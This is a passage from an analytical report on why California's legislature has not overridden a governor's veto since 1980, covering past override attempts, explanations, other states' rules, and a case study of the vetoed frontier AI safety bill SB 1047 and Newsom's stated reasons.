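| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 1,160 | 120 | 10.3% |
| All years | 7,801 | 1,051 | 13.5% |

California governors routinely veto bills. They vetoed at least a tenth of the bills they received in every year from 2004 to 2022 except 2021, according to Dayen (2023), the executive editor of The American Prospect magazine.

Legislators had the opportunity to override the 2025 vetoes. The Senate's daily file for 16 October 2025 already listed the override question for each bill, such as "Shall Senate Bill 274 become a law notwithstanding the objections of the Governor?" (California State Senate, 2025). Three months later, the *Senate Third Reading Packet* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) contained an analysis of each of the 49 Senate bills that Newsom had vetoed. One of them, a bill about tax revenue from protected farmland,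 had passed by 33 votes to 6 in the Senate and 67 to 2 in the Assembly. There is no report of an override vote on any of the 49, or on the 120 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2026.

### Attempts that failed

Legislators have tried to override vetoes since 1980, although some sources state or imply that they haven't. Three attempts reached a floor vote whose result or subject is known.

| Year | Governor | Bill | What happened |
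|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | George Deukmejian (R) | Bonds for school buildings | The Senate voted to override; the attempt failed in the Assembly |
| 1994 | Pete Wilson (R) | Deporting immigrant prisoners | The Senate voted to override, 27 to 12; the Assembly declined to take it up |
| 2012 | Jerry Brown (D) | Local operation of state parks | The Senate voted 13 to 22, far short of 27 |

The 1994 attempt came closest to succeeding. The Los Angeles Times' *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails* reports that the override got exactly the 27 votes it needed in the Senate, from 22 Democrats, two independents and three Republicans. The twelve senators who voted to uphold the veto were all Republicans, like Wilson. The override failed minutes later in the Assembly, where Republicans and a few Democrats refused permission to debate it. That was the last day the legislature's rules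 allowed an override, and aides to the bill's sponsor, Art Torres, said they would seek a rule change to gain another 15 days.

In January 2012 Sam Blakeslee, a Republican senator, forced a vote to override the governor's veto of his bill, which would have made it easier for cities and counties to run state parks that were about to close. McGreevy reports in *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto* that the vote followed party lines. The Democratic majority upheld the veto of a governor from its own party.

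As of 2024, the California legislature had not overridden the veto of a bill since 1979, but it had attempted to. The latest documented attempt is the Senate vote of 19 January 2012, which McGreevy and Vassar both recorded. CalMatters stated in 2024 that the legislature had not attempted an override since 1979, and Adler's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* also gave too early a date, putting the last override vote in 2003 without giving the bill or the result.

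Some override attempts never reach a vote, so a list of roll calls is incomplete. John Pérez, a former Assembly speaker, told Adler that he had twice tried to override vetoes as speaker but could not find the votes. Legislators tried repeatedly in Reagan's final term as governor, and Micheli reports that half of those attempts passed the Assembly and then failed in the Senate.

### The 170 veto-proof bills of 2024

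In 2024 Newsom vetoed 189 bills, including SB 1047, and the legislature overrode none of the vetoes. Using floor votes from its Digital Democracy project, CalMatters found that 170 of the bills, about 90 per cent, had passed both houses by more than the two-thirds needed for an override, and that about 96 per cent had passed at least one house by that margin.

The same was true in other years. In 2021, 56 of the 66 bills Newsom vetoed had passed both houses by at least two-thirds, the Los Angeles Times reported. Some vetoed bills had no votes against them, such as a 2023 bill to cap what patients pay for insulin at $35 a month, which passed 79 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. In 2015 Brown vetoed a bill on experimental drugs for dying patients that had passed 76 to 2 and 40 to 0.

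CalMatters did not say whether it counted two-thirds of the votes cast or two-thirds of all seats. SB 1047 belongs among the 170 bills by the first measure but among the other 19 by the second, because so many Assembly members did not vote. The number of bills with 54 Assembly votes and 27 Senate votes may therefore be lower than 170.

The count also doesn't measure how many of those bills would have survived a second vote. A legislator who voted for a bill in August may not vote to override its veto in January, because that means opposing the governor in public, and the legislator may have accepted the governor's reasons by then. Wilson, for example, vetoed a deportation bill that had passed the legislature without a dissenting vote, and after he lobbied hard to keep his veto, 12 senators voted to uphold it.

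In January 2026, the House failed to override President Trump's vetoes of two bills, on a Colorado water pipeline and a Florida flood control project, that Congress had passed without objection a month earlier. The overrides failed because dozens of Republicans voted against legislation they had previously supported (Cama, 2026, *House Republicans let Trump vetoes stand*).

A bill that passes almost unanimously can lose many supporters and still have enough votes for an override. The insulin bill could have lost 25 Assembly members and 12 senators, while a bill that passed the Assembly with 55 votes could have lost only one. CalMatters's figure of 170 includes both bills that a determined majority could probably have saved and bills that a few defections would have killed, so it is best read as close to the maximum number of possible overrides.

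The 189 vetoes of 2024 understate the governor's influence, because his objections also stop many bills before any floor vote. The Senate Appropriations Committee kills hundreds of bills a year in secret, often because the governor's administration wants it to, according to CalMatters (2025).

### Why the legislature leaves vetoes alone

The simplest explanation for the rarity of overrides before 2012 is a shortage of votes. Democrats usually controlled both houses but lacked two-thirds of the seats in each, so they needed Republican help, and Republicans had little reason to embarrass Deukmejian or Wilson. This explanation stopped applying in 2012, when Democrats won a two-thirds majority in both houses. They have held it most of the time since, although they briefly lost it in the Senate in 2018. Ballotpedia's *2026 California legislative session* lists them with 60 Assembly seats and 30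 Senate seats after the 2024 elections.

Even so, if no Republican joins them, the Democrats can lose only six Assembly members and three senators on an override. The Los Angeles Times noted in 2018 that a sizable group of business-aligned Democrats in the Assembly does not always vote with the party's liberal leaders. On a bill that the technology industry opposes, six defections are plausible.

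#### Party loyalty

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that party loyalty and self-protection keep legislators from acting. Loyalty does explain how members vote on overrides. The 12 senators who saved Wilson's veto and the 22 who saved Brown's all belonged to the governor's party.

But loyalty cannot be the whole explanation, because legislatures have often overridden governors of their own party. The governor's party held both houses in 22 of the 34 overrides on Vassar's list. In July 2021, Hawaii's Democratic legislature overrode Democratic governor David Ige's veto of a tourism funding bill. Hawaii requires a two-thirds vote, as California does, so it is a closer comparison than Arkansas, where Republicans needed only a simple majority to override their own governor, Asa Hutchinson, in April 2021.

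Governors also veto bills from their own party. *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (Micheli, 2025) reports that Democrats wrote 98 per cent of the Senate bills and 90.5 per cent of the Assembly bills that Newsom vetoed in 2025. They wrote 79 per cent of the bills he signed from each house, although committees wrote some of the rest.

#### Retaliation

Schnur also argued that "unhappy governors tend to issue more vetoes", especially against members who voted to override. Simple models of veto bargaining leave out this kind of retaliation. Retaliation is a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence for it.

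Brown is the only governor in the past 50 years whom the legislature overrode repeatedly, and he vetoed less afterwards. In 1982 he vetoed 1.8 per cent of the bills he received, the lowest rate on record. He may have had other reasons, and one governor proves little, but his case does not support the theory. Avoiding conflict with the governor does not guarantee a signature either. Caballero worked regularly with Newsom's team, yet Newsom vetoed seven of her bills in 2025, more than he vetoed from any other legislator. She attributed this to writing difficult bills.

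If fear of retaliation were the main obstacle, overrides should become more likely as a governor's term runs out. Newsom's last year seems to offer a test. In the final days of the 2026 session, he could not get the Assembly to pass a compromise on how much utilities must pay for wildfires. Miller (2026), in *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days*, took this as a sign of a departing governor's limited power. Weeks later, Newsom vetoed a bill, backed by Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, that would have barred federal immigration agents from state and local jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom vetoes bills to block federal immigration agents from state employment* (2026) quoted a response from Rivas's spokesperson, which thanked the speaker's colleagues for their results that year and did not mention an override.

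The test is weaker than it looks because a California governor can still retaliate when an override is easier. Governors leave office in January after an even-numbered year, so their last vetoes always come in September, when an override is hardest. Vetoes from the previous autumn are easier to override, but in early 2026 Newsom still had 1,160 bills to sign or veto.

#### The legislative calendar

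Dayen also blames the calendar, because the legislature returns months after the vetoes, when the frustration has usually faded. He says overrides are impossible in even-numbered years because a newly elected legislature returns. The old legislature can in fact reconvene before 30 November, but his description is fair in practice.

The calendar cannot explain what happens to vetoes in odd-numbered years. In January 2026, sitting senators had a list of 49 vetoed bills with an analysis of each, and the Senate had weeks to call a vote.

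#### Leaders' control of the floor

Legislative leaders decide which vetoes get serious attention. Darrell Steinberg, who led the Senate in 2012, said an override should happen only on an issue of "great importance" and only if he and the Republican leader agreed. Kevin de León, a later Senate leader, ruled out override votes on any of one year's vetoes. Dayen asked the leaders of both houses in 2023 whether they would schedule overrides and had received no reply when he published. CalMatters got no comment from either house's leader in 2024.

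A coalition has little hope of an override without the leaders, but their support is not enough. Pérez twice failed to find the votes while he was speaker. In 2012 Blakeslee, a member of the minority, obtained a Senate vote against the wishes of the majority's leader and lost heavily. Leaders can discourage a vote, but in the two cases where evidence exists, the override also lacked support among ordinary members.

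#### Term limits

Pérez argued that the legislature had ceded power to governors since term limits took effect. Dayen argues that members who can serve only a few years are ambitious for their next office and follow their leaders, and that crossing a governor of their own party might hurt them in the next election.

Term limits may have helped to keep California's legislature from overriding vetoes, but they did not cause it to stop, because voters adopted them in 1990, ten years after the last override. In 2012 voters relaxed the limits so that members could stay longer in one house, and in 2018 the Los Angeles Times suggested that these more experienced legislators might challenge the next governor. Newsom then vetoed 1,051 bills in eight years without an override.

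#### Letting the governor kill the bill

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that legislators are often "happy to let the governor be the naysayer". They can vote for a popular measure and let the governor take the blame for stopping it. Some are also persuaded by the governor's reasons. Juan Alanis, a Republican whose bill on homelessness and youth unemployment Newsom vetoed in 2024, gave him credit for watching the budget.

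Kousser's explanation is strongest for bills that cost the state money, because a legislator who supported a programme in principle can accept that the state cannot pay for it. CalMatters cited Micheli's analysis of the 2024 veto messages, in which 30 per cent of the vetoes rested on budget concerns, 27 per cent on disagreements over policy, and 22 per cent on the view that a bill was unnecessary or intruded on another agency or a local government. A frontier AI safety bill puts costs mainly on private developers, so a veto is more likely to be over policy, which leaves a real disagreement between legislators and the governor.

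The explanation doesn't fit well when sponsors keep fighting for their bills. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill by Scott Wiener, the senator who also wrote SB 1047, to license the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. It had passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. Susan Bonilla, the head of the California Pharmacists Association, publicly urged the legislature to override the veto. Dayen had written a year earlier that he had never seen an outside group do that. Wiener called it "a really, deeply bad veto" and said the legislature should be willing to override from time to time, but he didn't ask for a vote and was considering reintroducing the bill.

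#### A second bill instead of an override

Passing a new bill is often easier than overriding a veto, because it needs only a simple majority of each house and legislators can vote for it without defying the governor. La (2026), in *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk*, lists several examples from the end of the 2026 session. Legislators again sent Newsom a plan to open campus jobs to students without legal status, which he had vetoed in 2024, and a bill requiring data centre developers to disclose their water use. The water bill was nearly identical to one he had vetoed the year before under pressure from the technology industry. Its sponsors were relying on public opinion, which had since turned against data centres.

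The governor sometimes changes his position after a veto. Newsom vetoed paid pregnancy leave for teachers in 2019, then put a version in his May 2026 budget proposal, according to CBS News' *Newsom reverses course on California teacher paid leave after years of vetoes*. The Assembly's majority leader credited pressure from women in the legislature, while Newsom's office credited improved school funding.

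Regulation of AI at work followed a similar course. Senate Bill 7 would have required employers to tell workers when automated systems helped make decisions about them. In 2025 it passed the Senate 28 to 9, one vote more than an override needs, and the Assembly 45 to 17, nine votes too few. Newsom vetoed it, but in 2026 he signed rules that require human oversight of employment decisions made with AI.

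A sponsor who expects to get most of a bill enacted a year or two later has little reason to use political influence on an override. I think this is a better explanation than fear alone, because it also applies to legislators who have nothing to fear.

A long period without overrides also discourages new ones. Vassar writes that politicians see an override as a serious insult to the governor, and Wiener described the lack of overrides as part of the culture of the Capitol. Overrides were more common in the 1930s, so each one was less remarkable. Today the first members to try one would risk the governor's anger with no recent example to suggest that enough colleagues would follow them.

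### Rules and practice in other states

Every state lets its legislature override a veto, but the number of votes required differs.

| Votes required in each chamber | States |
|---|---|
| A majority of the members | Alabama, Arkansas, Indiana, Kentucky, Tennessee, West Virginia |
| Three-fifths | Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska, North Carolina, Ohio, Rhode Island |
| Two-thirds | The other 37, including California, Colorado, Hawaii and New York |

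The table simplifies some of the rules. Some states count only the members present, Nebraska has a single chamber, and Alaska's two chambers vote together. In the six states where a majority can override a veto, the coalition that passed a bill can normally pass it again, so a veto does little more than delay the bill and force a second public vote. In a chamber of 100 members, an override takes about nine more votes than a bare majority in a three-fifths state and about 16 more in a two-thirds state.

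Timing rules can matter as much as the number of votes. Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures* lists 25 states whose rules may let legislators override a veto issued after they have adjourned, either in a special session or at the next regular one. Others, such as Idaho, don't allow this, so a governor there who receives a bill late enough can veto it without the possibility of an override.

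Vetoes are common in some states where one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. MultiState, a lobbying firm, ranks the states by vetoes as a share of all legislation considered in the 2025 and 2026 sessions. Colorado comes first with 7.98 per cent, followed by California with 3.31, Wisconsin with 2.95 and New York with 1.22. Of these four, only Wisconsin has divided government. California's figure is far below Newsom's veto rate of 13.5 per cent because MultiState also counts bills that never reached a governor.

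Micheli counts 2,572 presidential vetoes since 1789, of which Congress overrode 110, or 4.3 per cent. At that rate, California's legislature would have overridden about 400 vetoes since 1980, but it has overridden none. The comparison is rough, because presidents veto few bills and choose important ones, while California's governors veto more than a hundred in most years, many of them minor. Still, the two-thirds rule cannot explain a difference this large, because Congress has the same rule.

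#### What studies of the states have found

The states are useful for studying whether override rules matter because their rules differ, while the federal rule has never changed. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) compared governors' budget requests with what legislatures enacted for fiscal years 1987 to 2011. Legislatures came closer to the governor's request in states where an override takes more votes. Governors whose preferences were far from the legislature's were also more likely to reach their budget goals in those states.

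This supports the idea that an override rule affects outcomes even when nobody uses it. But states seldom change their override rules, so the study mostly compares different states, and those that require a two-thirds vote may differ from those that require a majority in other ways that affect budgets. The finding may also not carry over to a frontier AI bill, because legislatures must pass a budget every year but never have to pass a bill regulating AI developers.

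Kousser and Justin Phillips showed in *The Power of American Governors* (2012) that this second difference matters a great deal. They followed the proposals that governors made in their annual addresses and found that governors did better on budgets than on other legislation. A legislature can ignore a policy proposal it dislikes, as the California Assembly did with Newsom's wildfire plan. When the governor wants to stop a bill, the advantage is reversed, because the governor only has to refuse it and the bill fails unless the legislature acts.

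Another study, which McGrath summarises on his website, looks at the size of the coalitions that pass bills. The researchers compared voting in North Carolina's legislature before and after the governor gained a veto in 1997, and coalition sizes across states with different override rules in the 1999–2000 session. They report that the veto affects how legislators form coalitions. A large majority therefore doesn't prove strong support, since sponsors may have collected the extra votes because of the veto rule.

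### Whether a veto-proof margin deters a veto

If a two-thirds majority deterred governors, they would veto bills passed by that margin less often than others. CalMatters reported that 90 per cent of the bills Newsom vetoed had passed by two-thirds, but it gave no matching share for the bills he signed, so its figure alone cannot show whether the majority deterred him. If 90 per cent of the signed bills had also passed by two-thirds, the margin made no difference to a bill's chances of being signed.

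The published numbers put an upper limit on how much a two-thirds vote deterred Newsom from vetoing bills. If all 1,017 bills he signed in 2024 had passed both houses by two-thirds, he would have vetoed 170 of 1,187 veto-proof bills, or 14.3 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent of all bills. If fewer of the signed bills had that margin, the rate for veto-proof bills was higher. The same calculation for 2021 gives at least 6.8 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent of all bills.

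A somewhat lower veto rate would not prove deterrence anyway, because bills that pass by wide margins tend to be less controversial, and a governor is more likely to agree with them for the same reasons legislators did.

Brown's two periods as governor suggest that a credible threat of an override can restrain vetoes. After the overrides of 1979 and 1980, he reduced his vetoes to 1.8 per cent of bills by 1982. When he returned to office, the legislature had not overridden a governor for a generation, and he vetoed 14 per cent of bills in the year that de León ruled out override votes. Democrats held the majority in both periods. But Brown told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that his restraint came from comity, the respect that one branch of government owes another, and he may also have liked the bills of 1982 better. Steve Boilard, a political analyst at Sacramento State University, compared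 the override to a nuclear weapon, which deters only if the other side thinks someone might use it, and thought it a mistake for leaders to rule it out in public.

The margin by which a bill passes probably matters more outside California. In the six states where a simple majority can override a veto, any bill passed by a majority of the members already has enough votes for an override, so a governor who vetoes it should expect to lose unless some supporters change their minds. The budget study supports this, since governors won less where overrides were easier. Neither finding shows that governors look at the vote on a particular bill before deciding whether to veto it.

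The California legislature can override a veto with 54 Assembly votes and 27 Senate votes, but it has not done so since 1980. Sponsors who expect a veto need legislative leaders to promise an override vote, and enough members to promise to support it, before the bill passes. Without those promises, the governor decides whether the bill becomes law, however many legislators voted for it.

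## SB 1047, the bill that passed and was vetoed

SB 1047 passed with a veto-proof margin in the Senate but not in the Assembly. Its supporters spent the month after passage trying to persuade Governor Newsom to sign it, and neither house held an override vote after he vetoed it.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as well as versions of those models that a developer had spent more than $10 million to train further. It would have applied to any company that did business in California, wherever the company was based.

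The bill's purpose was to prevent what it called critical harms. These were the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes committed autonomously by AI that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar severity also counted. Developers would have had these duties:

- Before training a covered model, they had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down.
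- Before releasing it, they had to assess its risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and file a statement explaining how they had complied.
- From 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- They could not punish employees who reported safety problems.

The bill would also have imposed some duties on companies that rent out computing power for training. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order to stop a violation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen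 the rules, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute would have served researchers and start-ups.

On 15 August, Wiener amended the bill on advice from industry, dropping a proposed state agency and the penalty of perjury. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, credits the developer Anthropic with changes that spared companies from punishment unless their models harmed the public.

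Wiener called the result a light-touch bill that held companies to promises many had already made voluntarily. Critics thought the bill was vaguely worded and would favour the largest companies, which could most easily afford to comply. They also argued that its "reasonable care" standard would require developers to be confident that nobody could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that the standard did not require certainty and that existing law already applied it to AI developers.

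### The three floor votes

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May, the Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments a day later. Under the joint rules of the California Legislature, the vote to accept the other house's amendments counts as the vote on final passage. The Senate's 30 votes in August, not its 32 in May, are therefore the ones to compare with the override requirement.

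| Vote | Ayes | Noes | No vote recorded | Needed to pass | Needed to override | Ayes compared with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 27 | 5 more |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 16 | 41 | 54 | 6 fewer |
| Senate, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 | 21 | 27 | 3 more |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, although the August amendments had made the bill milder. Only seven senators had no recorded vote in May, so at least one senator who had supported the bill then must have voted against it in August. Democrats held 31 of the 40 seats in October, so the 30 to 9 tally is consistent with a party-line vote with one Democrat missing, but the tally alone cannot confirm that.

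The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), in the version that the clerks corrected on 18 December. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the vote as 41 to 9, which may have been an early count, since a bill needs 41 votes to pass.

### How the Assembly divided

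The Journal lists members without their parties, so the breakdown below comes from matching names to parties. It has 62 Democrats, which matches CalMatters' count, and the 17 members classed as Republicans all voted against AB 1840, a housing bill that split the house almost entirely by party later that afternoon.

| Vote on SB 1047 | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aye | 46 | 2 | 48 |
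| No | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Present that day but did not vote | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Absent through illness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vacant seat | | | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 17 | 80 |

Both parties were divided on the bill in the Assembly. Only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it. Seven Democrats voted no: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The speaker, Robert Rivas, voted aye. In all, 16 of the 62 Democrats did not vote for the bill. The party could have spared only eight and still reached the 54 votes needed to override a veto without Republican help.

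The two members on sick leave were Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, both Democrats. The other 13 who did not vote had answered the roll that morning, and all 13 voted aye on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, each of which passed 77 to 0. Absence is therefore a poor explanation for their missing votes.

One of the 13, the Democrat Stephanie Nguyen, presided over the house from 3:33 to 3:48 pm, when the Assembly dealt with SB 1047. That may be why she cast no vote, although Jim Wood, who presided for most of the day, voted on other bills from the chair. The other Democrats were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. The Republicans were Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey.

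Members can oppose a bill, or avoid taking a side, by not voting. The clearest example from the same day is SB 1432, which would have given hospitals more time to meet earthquake standards. It passed 56 to 0, but 21 of the 77 members present did not vote. On AB 1840, which most members treated as a party matter, only six of those present did not vote. Thirteen did not vote on SB 1047, which is high for a contested bill. They probably include several members who disliked the bill but did not want to vote against a safety measure or a colleague's bill, though the vote counts don't prove what any one member thought.

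### Whether six more votes were within reach

If nobody had changed sides, SB 1047 would have reached the 54 votes it needed with the support of six of the nine Democrats who did not vote, and 57 with all nine. Two of the nine did not vote because of illness, and a third may have been in the chair. Counting all three as yes votes gives 51. The last three would have had to come from the other six Democrats who did not vote, the seven who voted no, or Republicans.

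Winning 54 Assembly votes, the two-thirds needed to override a veto, looks achievable for a vote on passage. The sponsors already had more votes than they needed to pass the bill and no reason to look for others, so the tally probably understates the support a determined campaign could have found, as Riker's size principle would suggest. A sponsor who wanted 54 would have spent August asking undecided members for their votes, and might have offered them further changes to the bill.

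An override would have been harder than passage because it required 54 Assembly members to vote against a governor who had by then published his objections. The 46 Democrats who voted aye in August had not taken that risk. For each one who withdrew, the sponsors would have needed one more of the doubtful members, and they had only 16 Democrats to draw on, including the two who were ill. The 48 August votes are therefore compatible with anything from a near miss to a heavy defeat in an override. The Senate could have lost three supporters and still overridden the veto.

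### Whether the legislature could still have acted

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, four weeks after the houses began their final recess, but an override was still legally possible. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a list of pending vetoes dated 8 October, includes SB 1047 as item 62 of 66, with the question of whether it should become law despite the governor's objections. According to the entry, the Senate must consider the question under Joint Rule 58.5, which sets the 60-day limit.

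Published guides differ on how that limit works. One summary by Micheli gives the legislature 60 legislative days or until final adjournment, whichever is shorter. Another guide by Micheli gives it 60 calendar days, not counting recess, and in the second year of a session starts the count when the legislature returns from its final recess. Neither 60-day count ran while the houses were in recess, so the real deadline for SB 1047 was the end of the session on 30 November, when a veto becomes final. Read literally, the second guide would have allowed a vote in December 2024 or later, which cannot be right because the veto was final by then.

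The legislature had 62 days after the veto to override it, but it had to reconvene in regular session to do so. The quickest way was for the leaders of the two houses to recall it. Speaker Rivas had voted for the bill, so his own opinion of it was not an obstacle.

Without the leaders, ten members would have had to start the process. If they had filed a request on 30 September, the leaders would have had until 10 October to answer. If the leaders had refused, the members could have petitioned both houses to return by 30 October, with the written agreement of two-thirds of each. That would have left a month for the override. The members could have started as late as 31 October and still had one day to vote before the session ended.

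The rules allowed an override, so the obstacles were political. Two-thirds of each house would have had to be willing to return in the weeks around the November election and overrule a governor of the majority's own party.

Senator Scott Wiener did not ask legislators to override the veto. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the veto a setback and a missed opportunity, and said he looked forward to working with the governor's AI experts in the legislature the next year. The statement also includes reactions from the three groups that sponsored the bill, none of which called for an override.

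### A month of lobbying one person

After 29 August, SB 1047 needed only Newsom's signature, so both sides lobbied him. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others in the entertainment industry, including Mark Hamill, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal, signed a letter urging him to approve the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, wrote to him too. Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times editorial board, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill.

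Opponents asked for a veto. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued that regulation should be left to the federal government because differing state rules would be confusing, and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, urged Newsom to protect innovation by vetoing the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, released a song made with AI whose lyrics asked for a veto. The Chamber of Commerce also wanted a veto.

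Anthropic's position was less clear, and reporters disagreed about it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted the company as a cautious supporter. IAPP reported that it had come to support parts of the bill but finally argued that the core aims would hold back innovation. Brice described Anthropic's letter to the governor, in which the company neither endorsed nor opposed the final text but wanted the state to adopt some framework. Her account is the most specific, and it fits co-founder Jack Clark's comment after the veto that the bill had been "a promising first step".

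In September Newsom presented himself as undecided. At Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, he said that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted regulation that supported risk-taking but not recklessness. He told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. He may have been joking or flattering both sides. But if he meant it, lobbying that month had a real chance of changing the result, and the August vote count was only one of many things he was considering.

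### When the governor's objections became known

Newsom first detailed his objections in the veto message. His September remarks were general and came after the houses had finished amending bills. The bill had been before the legislature for almost seven months, and Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the criticisms during the legislative process, "when there was time to make changes to the bill".

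The public record supports Wiener on the timing, though he is not a neutral witness and the governor's staff may have raised concerns in private. In August, sponsors could see what OpenAI, Meta and Pelosi disliked and amend the bill in response, but they could not know which of those objections the governor shared. Governors often avoid commenting on bills that are still changing, and the final text was only two weeks old when the houses passed it.

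Cameron and McCarty's models of uncertainty fit this case, because the sponsors chose a bill without knowing what the governor would accept, and he vetoed it. The models cannot settle whether the sponsors misjudged him, since risking a veto for a stronger bill can be sensible even when it ends in a veto. They do explain why the timing of the objections mattered. If Newsom had raised his September objections in July, the sponsors could have chosen between a bill he would sign and one they knew he would veto.

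### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He also thought the state had a role in regulating a technology with national security implications, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

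#### Size as the test

SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Newsom argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. Supporters had a practical reason for the threshold, which confined the duties to companies that could afford a $100 million training run and spared start-ups and academic researchers. A later law could have adjusted the threshold. Supporters could also answer that a gap in coverage is a better reason to extend a law to smaller models than to have no law for the large ones. Newsom's point is stronger if the number of operations used in training is a bad guide to danger, because the law would then concentrate effort on the wrong models.

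#### Use and setting

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it imposed "stringent standards" on basic functions if a large system performed them. Responding to the summary of the bill that opens the veto message, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

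The deeper disagreement is about what the danger is. If the worry is that AI will make bad decisions about loans, hiring or medical care, rules should depend on how a model is used, and a large model that corrects spelling needs no special supervision. SB 1047 was meant to address weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A model that can help build a weapon has that ability whatever its owner sells it for, so a rule based on use would come too late to address that danger.

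#### Evidence

The third complaint was that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Newsom pointed to work in progress, including guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and risk studies of California's infrastructure that he had ordered in 2023. Wiener called this complaint "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write the bill. Distinguished researchers did support it, but in 2024 their concern about catastrophic harm was largely a judgement about future systems. Others, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, opposed the bill.

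The dispute is therefore about who carries the burden of proof while evidence is missing. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, considered the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Newsom thought that legislating too early could put the wrong test into law and hold back useful innovation. He reminded the legislature that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

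#### Whether the reasons fit together

Wiener said that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom wanted the law to cover small models, which would widen it, and to exempt harmless uses of large ones, which would narrow it. These aims are consistent if he wanted a different kind of law, based on how models are used and on demonstrated risk. In that case, his position was neither simply stricter nor simply more lenient than the bill, and a weaker version of SB 1047 might not have satisfied him.

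Newsom's veto message gave sponsors little guidance on writing a bill he would sign. Some of his other vetoes that month were more specific. He returned SB 1022, a civil rights bill, because it gave a state department seven years to file certain complaints, and he invited the legislature to pass the rest with a shorter period. On SB 1047, he promised to work with legislators, experts and academics on "the appropriate path forward", but named no threshold, duty or clause that would win his signature.

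Newsom also did not object to SB 1047's cost, although he often cited cost in his vetoes that autumn. On 20 September he had vetoed another AI bill, SB 892, partly because it was not in the budget and partly because it would disrupt work his departments were already doing. SB 892 would have set standards for automated decision systems that the state buys. It would therefore have regulated AI by use, as he said he preferred, but that was evidently not enough by itself to make him sign it.

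### Other explanations for the veto

Many people doubted that the veto message gave all the governor's reasons. The other explanations they offered are all consistent with the veto, but the evidence for them varies.

#### Pressure from the industry

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Brice describes an intense lobbying campaign against it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, attributed the veto to the power of a wealthy industry that wanted to stay unregulated. Supporters could also point to the governor's announcement, on the day of the veto, that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, would help lead the work on new guardrails. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

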